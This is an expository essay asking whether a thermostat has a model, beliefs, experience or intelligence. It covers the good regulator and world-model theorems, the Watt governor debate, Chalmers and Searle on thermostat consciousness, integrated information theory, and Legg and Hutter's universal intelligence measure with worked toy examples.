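In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefined "model" and so proved a theorem that applies to every good regulator. They describe an agent by its internal states, the action it takes in each state, and a rule for how each sensor reading changes its state. The environment has its own states and a rule that determines how each action changes them and what reading the agent receives.

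An observer then chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty subset of the good set is closed, meaning that once the agent and its environment are in it, they never leave. Virgo and colleagues call such a subset a regulating set.

The observer interprets an agent in a given internal state as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that internal state. The theorem shows that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner updates her old belief to account for the action and the new reading, and rules out only the states that this information excludes. She may also forget some of what she has learned.

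Suppose McCarthy's three-state thermostat signals the furnace to turn on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and sends no signal at 20 °C, so the furnace stays as it was. At each step the room warms by one degree if the furnace is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The temperature then repeats the cycle 19, 20, 21, 20. If the good set is every combination of temperature and furnace state with the room between 19 and 21 °C, there are at least two regulating sets. The narrow one contains only the four combinations in this cycle, while the wider one allows the furnace to be on or off at each temperature.

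| Thermostat's state | Message | Belief, narrow set | Belief, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cold | Turn on | 19 °C, furnace off | 19 °C |
| OK | None | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Too hot | Turn off | 21 °C, furnace on | 21 °C |

With the narrow set, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 °C and the furnace is off, and it sends the message to turn on. The next reading is 20 °C. A careful reasoner would conclude that the furnace is now on, but the thermostat enters the same "OK" state whether the room is warming or cooling, so it forgets the furnace's state. When the next reading is 21 °C, it concludes that the furnace must be on. With the wider set, it never has a belief about the furnace, as McCarthy said of his thermostat. Both interpretations are correct by the theorem's standards, and the observer chooses between them.

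The goals differ from McCarthy's, though. His thermostat believes that the room is too cold and wants it to be OK. Under the 2025 theorem, a good regulator always believes that its goal is being met, so this thermostat holds that belief even at 19 °C.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these interpretations are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief about the door never changes. Likewise, the heater that runs at a steady 40 percent always believes that the room is somewhere between 19 and 21 °C. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with the evidence. The thermostat is less trivial than the doorstop because its beliefs follow its readings, but its state is only a copy of the latest reading.

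Almost everything else in the thermostat's "model", such as how fast the furnace warms the room, comes from the observer's description of the house. If we added the draughts in every room to that description, the same three states would count as having beliefs about draughts. The theorem doesn't require the described house to be the real one. This makes precise McCarthy's excuse for crediting a thermostat with beliefs after someone has cut its wires, which is that we are describing it as if it were in a house where the wires are intact.

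### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When the engine slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that cognition might work without representations. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts how he contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no symbols and performs no separate steps. If it doesn't need to represent the engine, a thermostat presumably doesn't need to represent the room.

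Bechtel (1998) replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, and answered van Gelder's four arguments in turn.

Van Gelder first observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answered that they rely on one without using the word. The speed of a flywheel can't open a valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle put the speed into a form the valve could use. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but said that here the valve also uses the angle to control the speed.

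Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms properly correlates with the speed, because the arms always lag behind when the speed changes. Bechtel thought this showed only that the arms sometimes misrepresent the speed slightly. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed are continuously "both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", and that this relationship is too subtle for the notion of representation to describe. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing couldn't stand in for another while also affecting it.

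Bechtel's argument is stronger, at least for the modest kind of representation he defends. His replies also work for the thermostat, where the metal strip stands in for the room's temperature and the switch uses it. But the strip and the governor's arms stand in only for current conditions. Bechtel himself called such representations very low-level, and distinguished them from the kind that long-range planning may need to deal with things that aren't present.

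Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg proposed another reading in 2020, in which the governor performs inference, meaning that it estimates hidden causes from the available evidence. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) substantially qualifies this claim. In its account, the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment from an outside observer's perspective, whereas a brain that predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors is better described as *having* one.

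The same paper suggests that we are justified in saying a system has a model if this leads to new predictions that we can check. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room cools to 19 °C, however cold it is outside. If it had a model of how its house loses heat, we might expect it to switch the heater on earlier on a freezing night.

### What an agent needs for goals with several steps

Researchers now use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use it more precisely, for a model that estimates the probability of every possible next state, given each state and action, with a limit on how wrong the estimate can be. The thermostat's strip isn't a world model in this sense, because it registers only the room's present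 state and not how heating would change it.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. It accepts goals made of several steps in order, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

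We can recover a world model from the choices of any such agent. Suppose a boiler lights on 70 percent of attempts, and we want to find this number without testing the boiler or looking inside the agent. We give the agent a goal with two options. It can press a red button and then make ten attempts of which at most k succeed, or press a blue button and then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed. We raise k from zero and watch which button it presses first. A perfect agent presses blue up to k = 6, because the chance of seven or more successes is 65 percent. It switches to red at k = 7, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62 percent. From the switch, we can infer that the boiler lights about seven times in ten.

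For an imperfect agent, the switch may come a little early or late. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Each attempt takes two steps and the button takes one more, so ten attempts have a depth of 21. With δ = 0.1, ten attempts give the boiler's probability to within 0.15, and a hundred give it to within 0.05. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

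Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from about 0.16 when the agents had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.03 when they had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one anyway, a claim that rests on the proof.

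The proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, the theorem can still imply that it has a model of how those states change. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states rather than to what the agent observes, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent might need no knowledge of the underlying world.

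### Why the thermostat is exempt

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if it only pursues goals it must achieve at the next step. It has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. If the room is cold, trying the boiler is the best move whether it lights seven times in ten or once in ten. The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good and the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities for those effects.

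A thermostat doesn't match this description perfectly. Keeping a room near 20 °C all winter isn't an immediate goal, and a thermostat can't pursue every immediate goal, since we can only change the dial. But it keeps the temperature there by repeatedly making the same kind of choice, heating when the room is too cold and stopping when it is too warm. None of these choices depends on what the room will be like in an hour.

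We can see this by moving the thermostat to a caravan that loses heat twice as fast as Henzinger's room. The heater now runs for about two hours at a time and stays off for half an hour, instead of running for 40 minutes and staying off for an hour. The switching rule hasn't changed, so this difference comes entirely from the caravan. Since the same rule works in both places, we can't use it to work out how fast either one loses heat. At most, if we assume that the thermostat controls temperature well, we can infer that a room gets warmer with the heater on than with it off.

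An ordinary thermostat needs no world model. A controller that had to start heating as late as possible and still have the room at 20 °C by seven in the morning would need a model of how fast the room warms up. With an ordinary thermostat, only the engineer who chose the size of the heater had to know anything like that.

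## Chalmers on whether a thermostat could be conscious

Beliefs, purposes and internal models all have to do with what a system does or could do, but experience seems to be different. If Anna is on holiday and reads on her phone that her house is at 12 °C, she believes the house is cold but doesn't feel cold. Someone who wakes up shivering may feel cold before forming any belief about the room. Philosophers call the feeling phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience, and say that a system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, which is presumably not true of a blanket. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat.

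Someone could deny that a thermostat believes anything and still wonder whether it feels something. Chalmers discussed the possibility that it does in a short commentary and a book chapter.

### From a small network to a thermostat

Dan Lloyd proposed modeling conscious experience with connectionist networks, which consist of simple interconnected units. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that captures distinctions among the sounds of English. Chalmers replied in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* that stopping at networks seemed faint-hearted, and he asked what it is like to be a thermostat.

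Chalmers argued that the thermostat meets Lloyd's own standards very well. We can interpret its states as representing the world's temperature, and it distinguishes hot from cold, as we do. Lloyd also emphasised superposition, in which the same units carry several pieces of information at once. A thermostat can't do that, but Chalmers suggested that a two-unit "superthermostat" could, and he doubted that superposition mattered. He imagined a traumatised creature that had lost every distinction except hot and cold, and argued that it would still have experiences, though very simple ones.

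The commentary is partly a joke at Lloyd's expense, but Chalmers thought that Lloyd had noticed something important. It is hard to say what kind of processing experience requires, and the obvious candidates seem to demand too much:

- *Reportability.* Dogs and cats can't report their experiences, but they probably have them.
- *Introspection.* People seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see things without being able to think about its own seeing.
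- *Complexity.* Life requires complexity, but only because adaptation and reproduction do. If experience requires complexity, there must be some function that the complexity makes possible, and nobody has identified it.

To Chalmers, the most essential feature of the processes behind human colour vision seemed to be that they draw certain distinctions and make the results available for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does this too. He concluded that it was "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

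This is a modest conclusion, and the argument doesn't support a stronger one. Chalmers rejects reportability and introspection by pointing to animals that we already think are conscious. We think so largely because they resemble us in many ways, and the thermostat resembles us in only one of those ways. His list of candidates is also short, leaving out learning, for example, and having a body to keep alive.

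Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk is conscious, because a model is supposed to explain something. A network can explain how a system tells two sounds apart, but not why telling them apart should feel like anything. A bigger network would only explain more abilities. For Chalmers, the model's simplicity makes it easier to see a problem that any model of processing would have.

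### The double-aspect principle

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) looked for laws connecting physical processes with experience, and suggested that they might involve information. He used the word in a minimal sense, borrowing Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is a difference that makes a difference. To find the information in an object, we choose a causal pathway, such as the one from a light switch to its light. Two physical states of the object count as the same information state if they have the same effect at the end of that pathway. The switch can be in infinitely many positions, but the light is either on or off, so the switch has two information states.

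Colour experiences vary systematically along three dimensions, and the brain must encode the same three dimensions somewhere, because people can describe and match the colours they see. Chalmers generalised from such cases to a double-aspect principle, that information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect. On this view, every experience corresponds to an information state that the brain also realises physically. At least some physically realised information also comes with experience, and whether a thermostat has any experience depends on which information that includes.

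Chalmers chose information mainly because it might explain what people say about consciousness. When the brain's central processes register that something is red, they have access only to a position in a space of possible colours, not to the wavelengths of the light or the neurons involved. If asked how red differs from green, such a system could answer only that they are just different. Chalmers thought it would be a strange coincidence if our judgments about consciousness had one source and consciousness itself had another, so he suggested that information might be responsible for both. But a thermostat makes no judgments about its own states, so this argument gives no direct reason to think that its information comes with experience.

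### Three states and no stopping point

In the book's section "What is it like to be a thermostat?", Chalmers explored what would follow if all information came with experience. His thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. It would then have three different experiences with no further structure, and Chalmers wrote that it would "not be very interesting to be a thermostat". We might compare these experiences to seeing only black, white or grey, but Chalmers said that even this gives them too much structure, because a visual field has dimensions.

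To make this seem less crazy, he started with human beings and worked his way down through simpler systems. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mice are probably conscious, and the natural assumption is that their experience is about as rich as their perception.
2. The same reasoning applies to lizards, fish and slugs, whose perception is simpler but still makes many distinctions.
3. If experience stopped somewhere among these animals, then either it would vanish abruptly while perception was still fairly rich, or it would fade faster than perception did. Both seem unlikely.
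4. So we should expect the simplest experience in a system with the simplest kind of perception, and a thermostat is such a system.

Chalmers added that it would be odd if a system with *n* elements could not be conscious but one with *n* + 1 could. Dennett saw no single point at which an improved thermostat starts to represent its surroundings, and he could treat belief as having borderline cases, as baldness does. Chalmers thought borderline cases much less plausible for experience, since it is hard to imagine a system for which it is neither true nor false that it feels anything.

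Chalmers also argued that many reasons for denying that a thermostat is conscious would count equally against brains. We could build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in, but parents don't put any into a baby's brain either. We can't find a place where someone could have experiences inside a thermostat or inside a brain. We can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning experience, and he expected that we would eventually be able to do the same for brains.

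The weakest step is the one from slugs to thermostats. A slug has a nervous system that learns, so it differs from a thermostat in more than complexity. Experience could also begin suddenly without beginning at an arbitrary point. Water freezes at a particular temperature for a physical reason, and experience might begin when a system acquires a particular kind of organisation. Chalmers could fairly reply that nobody has shown what that organisation is. His point about borderline cases also depends on his view that no physical or functional facts constitute experience. Someone who thinks experience consists in certain functions could accept that some systems are borderline cases.

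Chalmers didn't claim to have shown that thermostats are conscious. He thought there might well be a constraint on which information comes with experience, but suspected that thermostats might satisfy it. He also allowed that they might have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar properties that make up experience. He thought it more likely than not that the key to consciousness lay outside the double-aspect theory.

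If thermostats have experiences because all information does, then experience is almost everywhere. A rock expands and contracts with the temperature, so it has information states too. Chalmers thought it might be better to say that a rock contains conscious systems than that the rock itself is conscious, just as his office contained him but did not have his experiences. In his view a thermostat is different because we pick it out as an information-processing system, which gives it a "canonical" set of information states.

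### Searle's review

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) attacked Chalmers's book, and the conscious thermostat was one of his favourite targets. Searle complained that when Chalmers reaches an absurd conclusion, he simply accepts it, like someone who calculates that 2 + 2 = 7 and says that perhaps it does.

Chalmers asked anyone who found the idea crazy to say what a thermostat lacks. Searle answered that brains cause consciousness, so anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum that brains need. Similarly, a diesel engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. As in 1980, Searle allowed that other materials might have the necessary powers, but he wrote that the thermostat on his wall "does not have enough structure even to be a remote candidate for consciousness".

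He also pointed out that thermostats have no common physical structure to examine. Even a person could do the job by watching a thermometer and switching the furnace on and off. This matters if experience depends on particular physical processes, as Searle held. Chalmers held that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so for him the variety of materials is no objection. On either view, the person watching the thermometer has experiences that the metal strip in a thermostat doesn't.

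The New York Review of Books published a letter from Chalmers and a reply from Searle that May. Chalmers wrote that the necessary causal powers turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness, which is true but unhelpful. He said they were arguing about whether a thermostat has enough structure, and that if we knew what structure was required, "the mind-body problem would be half-solved". Searle replied that general anaesthetics and blows to the head show that consciousness depends on specific processes in the nervous system, and that thermostats have nothing remotely like them.

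In a longer response online, Chalmers agreed that the only systems we know to be conscious are living things with certain nervous systems. It doesn't follow that simpler systems aren't conscious, so the evidence supports agnosticism about them. Searle's evidence does seem too weak to establish his conclusion, since an anaesthetic can show which processes matter in a brain but not whether different processes could produce consciousness in other systems. But it gives us much better grounds for ascribing experience to brains than anyone has for ascribing it to thermostats. We can ask patients what they remember after an operation, whereas no experiment on a thermostat would show whether it had stopped feeling something.

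Searle and Chalmers also disagreed about what Chalmers had claimed in the book. Searle said that Chalmers was committed to panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, and didn't believe him when he called himself agnostic. Searle quoted his remark that "thermostats are really no different from brains here". In context, this means only that understanding how either one works gives us no reason to mention consciousness. Chalmers was right that panpsychism follows only from the unconstrained version of his principle, and that he also considers a constrained version in the book. But Searle's impression is understandable, because Chalmers defends the unconstrained version at much greater length in the chapter.

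### Which information, and which system?

Searle's other objection was that information exists only for observers. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age only for someone who can interpret them, and something is a thermostat only for someone who can use it as one. If information didn't depend on observers, he argued, everything would contain it and the notion of information would be empty. Chalmers replied that everything has mass too, and the notion of mass isn't empty. We explain the sun's gravity by how much mass it has, and a theory of consciousness would similarly explain a system's consciousness by the particular information in it.

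This answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't settle which information in a thermostat counts. Once we choose the pathway from the strip to the heater, the strip objectively has two relevant states. If we choose the pathway from the strip to its shadow on the wall, the strip has a continuous range of states, because every degree of bending moves the shadow. The unconstrained principle gives no reason to favour the heater over the shadow, so the thermostat would seem to have both sets of experiences. Chalmers calls the states that control the heater canonical, but they seem to be canonical because of what people use thermostats for, which is close to Searle's point.

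Chalmers recognised the same difficulty in the brain, where slightly different pathways would give slightly different sets of experiences. He found the idea of so many sets of experiences more counterintuitive than conscious thermostats. One constraint he considered was that information comes with experience only if something amplifies it, so that it has a large effect further along. That constraint might exclude the shadow, but the thermostat would easily meet it, since a slight bend in a metal strip controls a boiler.

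The neuroscientist Romain Brette raised a related problem in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* In the television series *Bewitched*, Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, then unfreezes without noticing. Brette takes it as clear that nobody experiences anything while frozen. He concludes that a device in a fixed state can't experience anything either, because experience requires change over time. He leaves open whether the thermostat and the room together might have experiences, since they keep changing each other. Chalmers had also asked whether a thermostat would feel anything while in a constant state, and said he didn't know.

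Brette also argues that a thermostat couldn't be conscious *of temperature*. If someone replaced its sensor with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work the same way. A tiny scientist inside would observe a signal switching between two values, but could not discover that it had anything to do with heat. One reader objected that injecting current into the visual part of a person's brain makes the person really experience a flash, although there is no light. So Brette's argument casts doubt on whether a thermostat feels warm or cold, but not on whether it feels anything at all. Chalmers had claimed only that its experiences would differ from one another.

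### What integrated information theory implies

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more definite answer. It starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a unified whole, and sets out what a physical system must be like to have them. Roughly, the system's parts must affect one another in a way that we can't reduce to separate parts acting on their own. IIT's measure of this is integrated information, written Φ.

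The theory's standard simple example was originally an example of a system that isn't conscious. *Qualia* (2009) compares a person looking at a blank screen with a photodiode, a light sensor that registers whether the screen is on or off. The photodiode presumably sees nothing, and it distinguishes only two possibilities, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. The person distinguishes the lit screen from every other experience they could have had.

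Oizumi and colleagues (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, described two photodiodes with different wiring. In the first, a detector sends a signal to an output and receives nothing back. According to integrated information theory, this *feed-forward* arrangement has no experience. In the second, the detector D switches on another element, P, which sends a signal back to D. D also has two inputs from outside, and it comes on if at least two of its three inputs are on. Under the theory, this photodiode has a Φ of 1 and is minimally conscious. Its experience is something like "it is like this rather than not like this", and a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have exactly the same experience.

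The conscious photodiode works very much like a thermostat with a dead band. Suppose that one outside input is on whenever the room is below 21 °C, the other is on whenever it is below 19 °C, and D controls the heater:

| Room | Outside inputs on | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | Two | On, whatever P does |
| Between 19 and 21 °C | One | On only if P is on |
| Above 21 °C | None | Off, whatever P does |

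If the room changes slowly, P keeps the heater in its previous state throughout the dead band. The stored bit that prevents chattering would therefore give this thermostat a minimal experience. But below 19 °C, P makes no difference to D, so the two no longer affect each other. The theory treats the outside inputs as fixed, so the experience should then stop, and the thermostat would feel something only while the temperature was within the dead band. Oizumi and colleagues also say that with one outside input on, the experience is the same whatever states D and P are in, so heating and not heating would feel the same. Chalmers had expected each of the thermostat's information states to feel different.

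*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) suggests that a thermostat could have an extremely rudimentary consciousness under integrated information theory (IIT), because it takes in a temperature and responds to it. But responding to temperature isn't enough under IIT, which assigns no consciousness to purely feed-forward systems, and a thermostat with one threshold and no memory is feed-forward. A reader made this point to Brette, who replied that the thermostat isn't exactly feed-forward if we consider its connection with its environment, because it affects the room temperature it responds to.

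In the current version of the theory, that loop doesn't make the thermostat itself conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis et al., 2023) says that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on how the system interacts with its surroundings. Any experience produced by the loop through the room would belong to a larger system made up of the thermostat, the heater and the air. Under the theory, conscious systems also can't overlap, so when two candidates share parts, only the one with more integrated information (measured as φₛ) is conscious. A thermostat with its own internal loop might therefore have no experience while it was part of a more integrated larger system, but gain one if someone cut the wires to the heater.

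It may seem strange that cutting wires outside the thermostat could make it conscious, since the theory also says that experience exists "for itself". Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend the theory against a general version of this objection. They hold that outside matter may affect whether something is conscious, as long as the answer doesn't depend on an observer's point of view.

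Version 4.0 of integrated information theory still gives any purely feed-forward system a φₛ of zero, but parts of such a system may be conscious separately. Albantakis and colleagues compare three tiny circuits that each count eight coins before opening a tollbooth gate. All three do the same thing, but the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second only 3.64. The third has no integrated information as a whole and splits into three very small conscious systems. The memoryless thermostat might also have no experience as a whole, while some of its parts do.

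A feed-forward thermostat could also imitate one with a dead band. It would need a chain of parts to pass along recent readings, which would show whether the room had last reached 19 or 21 °C. In the 100-minute cycle described earlier, a little over an hour of readings would be enough. Both thermostats would switch the heater on and off at the same times, but according to IIT the original would have an experience and the imitation, as a whole, would not.

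IIT doesn't yet give a number for a real thermostat, so we should be careful about applying any of these figures to one. The Φ of 1 belongs to a diagram with two elements, and Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, only for diagrams whose parts we assume to be indivisible. The theory requires us to compare every way of dividing the system into parts and states, but its formulas don't give a unique answer if, in even one of these descriptions, what happens next depends on the past as well as the present. A heated room described only by its temperature is an example, since at 20 °C it may be either warming or cooling.

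### Small networks and a list of indicators

IIT's supporters accept that very simple systems can be conscious, but other theories may imply the same thing without their supporters intending it. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) observed that a handful of artificial neurons could satisfy many proposed models of consciousness. If a theory equates consciousness with feedback between neurons, for example, then two neurons connected in a loop should be conscious. Its supporters must either accept this or say what else is needed. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made this one of the tests they applied to leading theories in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*.

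A supporter could reply that the theory describes what separates conscious from unconscious processing in a human brain, and wasn't meant to apply to two neurons on their own. That is reasonable, but then we can't use the theory to decide whether a thermostat is conscious. Adding a minimum size would exclude the thermostat, but someone would have to explain why that size matters, and Chalmers raised the same difficulty about complexity.

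Butlin, Long and colleagues took a different approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and returned to it in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They drew a list of indicators from several scientific theories of consciousness. An AI system that has more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single indicator settles the matter. The thermostat does badly on the main ones:

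| Indicator | Thermostat |
|---|---|
| Feedback in the processing of sensory input | At most the stored bit |
| Organised, integrated perceptions | No |
| Specialised parts that share information through a common workspace | No |
| Monitoring of how reliable its own perceptions are | No |
| A model of its own attention | No |
| Prediction of its sensory input | No |
| Learning from feedback and balancing competing goals | Has one goal and doesn't learn |
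| A model of how its actions affect what it senses | Its actions affect its readings, but it has no model of this |

This is a better reason to doubt that thermostats are conscious than Searle's remark about structure, because it is specific about which structure is missing. But it depends on theories that researchers developed mainly by studying people, and on the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Searle rejects that assumption, and it is incompatible with IIT. Chalmers could add that the list describes what makes human experience so rich, and that a thermostat's experience, if it had one, would lack nearly all of that richness.

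## How a thermostat scores on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Most people who argue about whether a thermostat has beliefs or experiences expect a yes or no answer. Intelligence more obviously comes in degrees, so we can ask how much of it a thermostat has. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed an equation for measuring the intelligence of any machine. They first condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They don't mention thermostats, but they say their definition applies to any system that takes in and sends out information to achieve goals.

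### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment sends "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1 and "hot" with a reward of 0.3.

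Legg and Hutter identify an agent with its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far. Its score doesn't depend on how it produces its actions, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Searle's Chinese room doesn't trouble them, because understanding matters to them only if it improves a system's performance.

Legg and Hutter note that if we rename the parts, the same framework describes a controller and its plant, the system it acts on. A thermostat therefore fits easily, with its readings as observations and its switching as actions. But it has no input for rewards, and its goal, the set point, is part of the device. Legg and Hutter decided against building goals into agents this way because each agent would then have only one goal. With a reward signal, we can set an agent any task by choosing what to reward, as trainers do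 with animals. We can still give a thermostat rewards, but its actions will never depend on them. We can call this a reward-ignoring policy.

An agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.

Success in a single environment can't be a measure of intelligence, whichever environment we choose. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, gives a short proof for deterministic environments and agents. In any such environment, a second agent can get the same reward as the first by repeating its actions from a list, without observing anything. The timer that ran the heater for 40 minutes in every 100 matched the thermostat in this way until the weather changed.

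Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, for example, the right answer for what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

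They measure how simple an environment is by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. This length depends on the programming language, so we also have to choose a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. The universal intelligence of a policy is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the policy, and Υ(π) is its score.
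- μ is an environment, and Σ tells us to add up the results for all the computable environments.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter think this is acceptable in a definition. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all, even though we can test a sequence for only some of them.

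### Where the thermostat belongs in the ranking

Legg and Hutter ranked several agents by reasoning about the equation:

| Agent | What it does | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Chooses every action at random | Lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly |
| Deep Blue | Plays chess | Very low |
| Table learner | Records which rewards followed each action after each observation, then takes the best action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise | Above the random agent and Deep Blue |
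| Table learner with a longer memory | Does the same using the last two rounds | Above the table learner |
| Look-ahead learner | Also plans for the next two rewards instead of one | Higher again |
| AIXI | Weighs up every computable environment and always takes the action with the best prospects | Highest possible, but no computer could run it |

Legg and Hutter use a small environment to show what each improvement adds. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. The table learner can't discover this because it doesn't record its own previous action. Another environment is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will usually rest. Legg and Hutter didn't try to score humans,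 but suspected that humans might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores badly because it can only play chess, and chess has little weight since it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

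The thermostat belongs near the bottom with Deep Blue, since it also does one job and never adapts. It might score higher than Deep Blue, because simpler environments carry more weight. If chess takes 100 bits more to describe than keeping a room warm, success in the room counts 2^100 times as much as success at chess. But both machines would also earn some rewards by luck in other environments, and we can't say which would earn more. On the slide, for example, the observation never changes, so a simple thermostat would repeat one action forever and would play perfectly if that action happened to be climbing.

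In the thermostat's own environment, the table learner soon learns that heating is rewarded when the room is cold. It still chooses at random 10 percent of the time, but half of those choices are right, so it then takes the right action 95 percent of the time. It does the thermostat's job almost as well as the thermostat, and it can learn other jobs.

### A toy example

We can see how the equation works by pretending that there are only four environments. Each lasts for 1,000 rounds. In every round the reading is cold or hot with equal chance, whatever the agent has done (which is not true of a real room), and the agent either heats or stops heating. Each right choice earns 0.001, so a perfect agent earns 1. The environments differ only in which choices are right:

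| Environment | When cold | When hot | Thermostat earns | Random agent earns | Table learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room | Heat | Stop | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The reverse | Stop | Heat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Always heat | Heat | Heat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Always stop | Stop | Stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The learner's 0.95 ignores the few extra mistakes it makes at the start.

The complexities in this example are stipulated, not calculated from any real programming language. Suppose that on one reference machine the room and the reverse take 3 bits each to describe, while the other two environments take 2 bits each. The weights are then 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, and the thermostat's score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375. On a second machine, the room takes 1 bit and each of the others takes 7. The scores are:

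| Complexities | Thermostat | Random agent | Table learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.7125 |
| 1, 7, 7, 7 | 0.508 | 0.262 | 0.497 |

On the first machine, the thermostat scores no higher than an agent that tosses a coin, because its losses in the reverse cancel its gains in the room. It scores higher than the coin-tosser whenever the room has more weight than the reverse.

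The room needs a larger relative weight for the thermostat to beat the learner. If the other three environments have equal weights, the room's weight must be more than 37 times that of each. A gap of five bits makes it only 32 times as large, but a gap of six makes it 64 times as large. The gap on the second machine is six bits, so the thermostat scores higher than the learner there.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect the ranking. Switching machines can raise an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. They expected this number to be small for reasonable machines, and thought that natural choices of machine did not much affect their ranking of simple agents. But in the toy example, the ranking reverses even though no environment's complexity changes by more than five bits.

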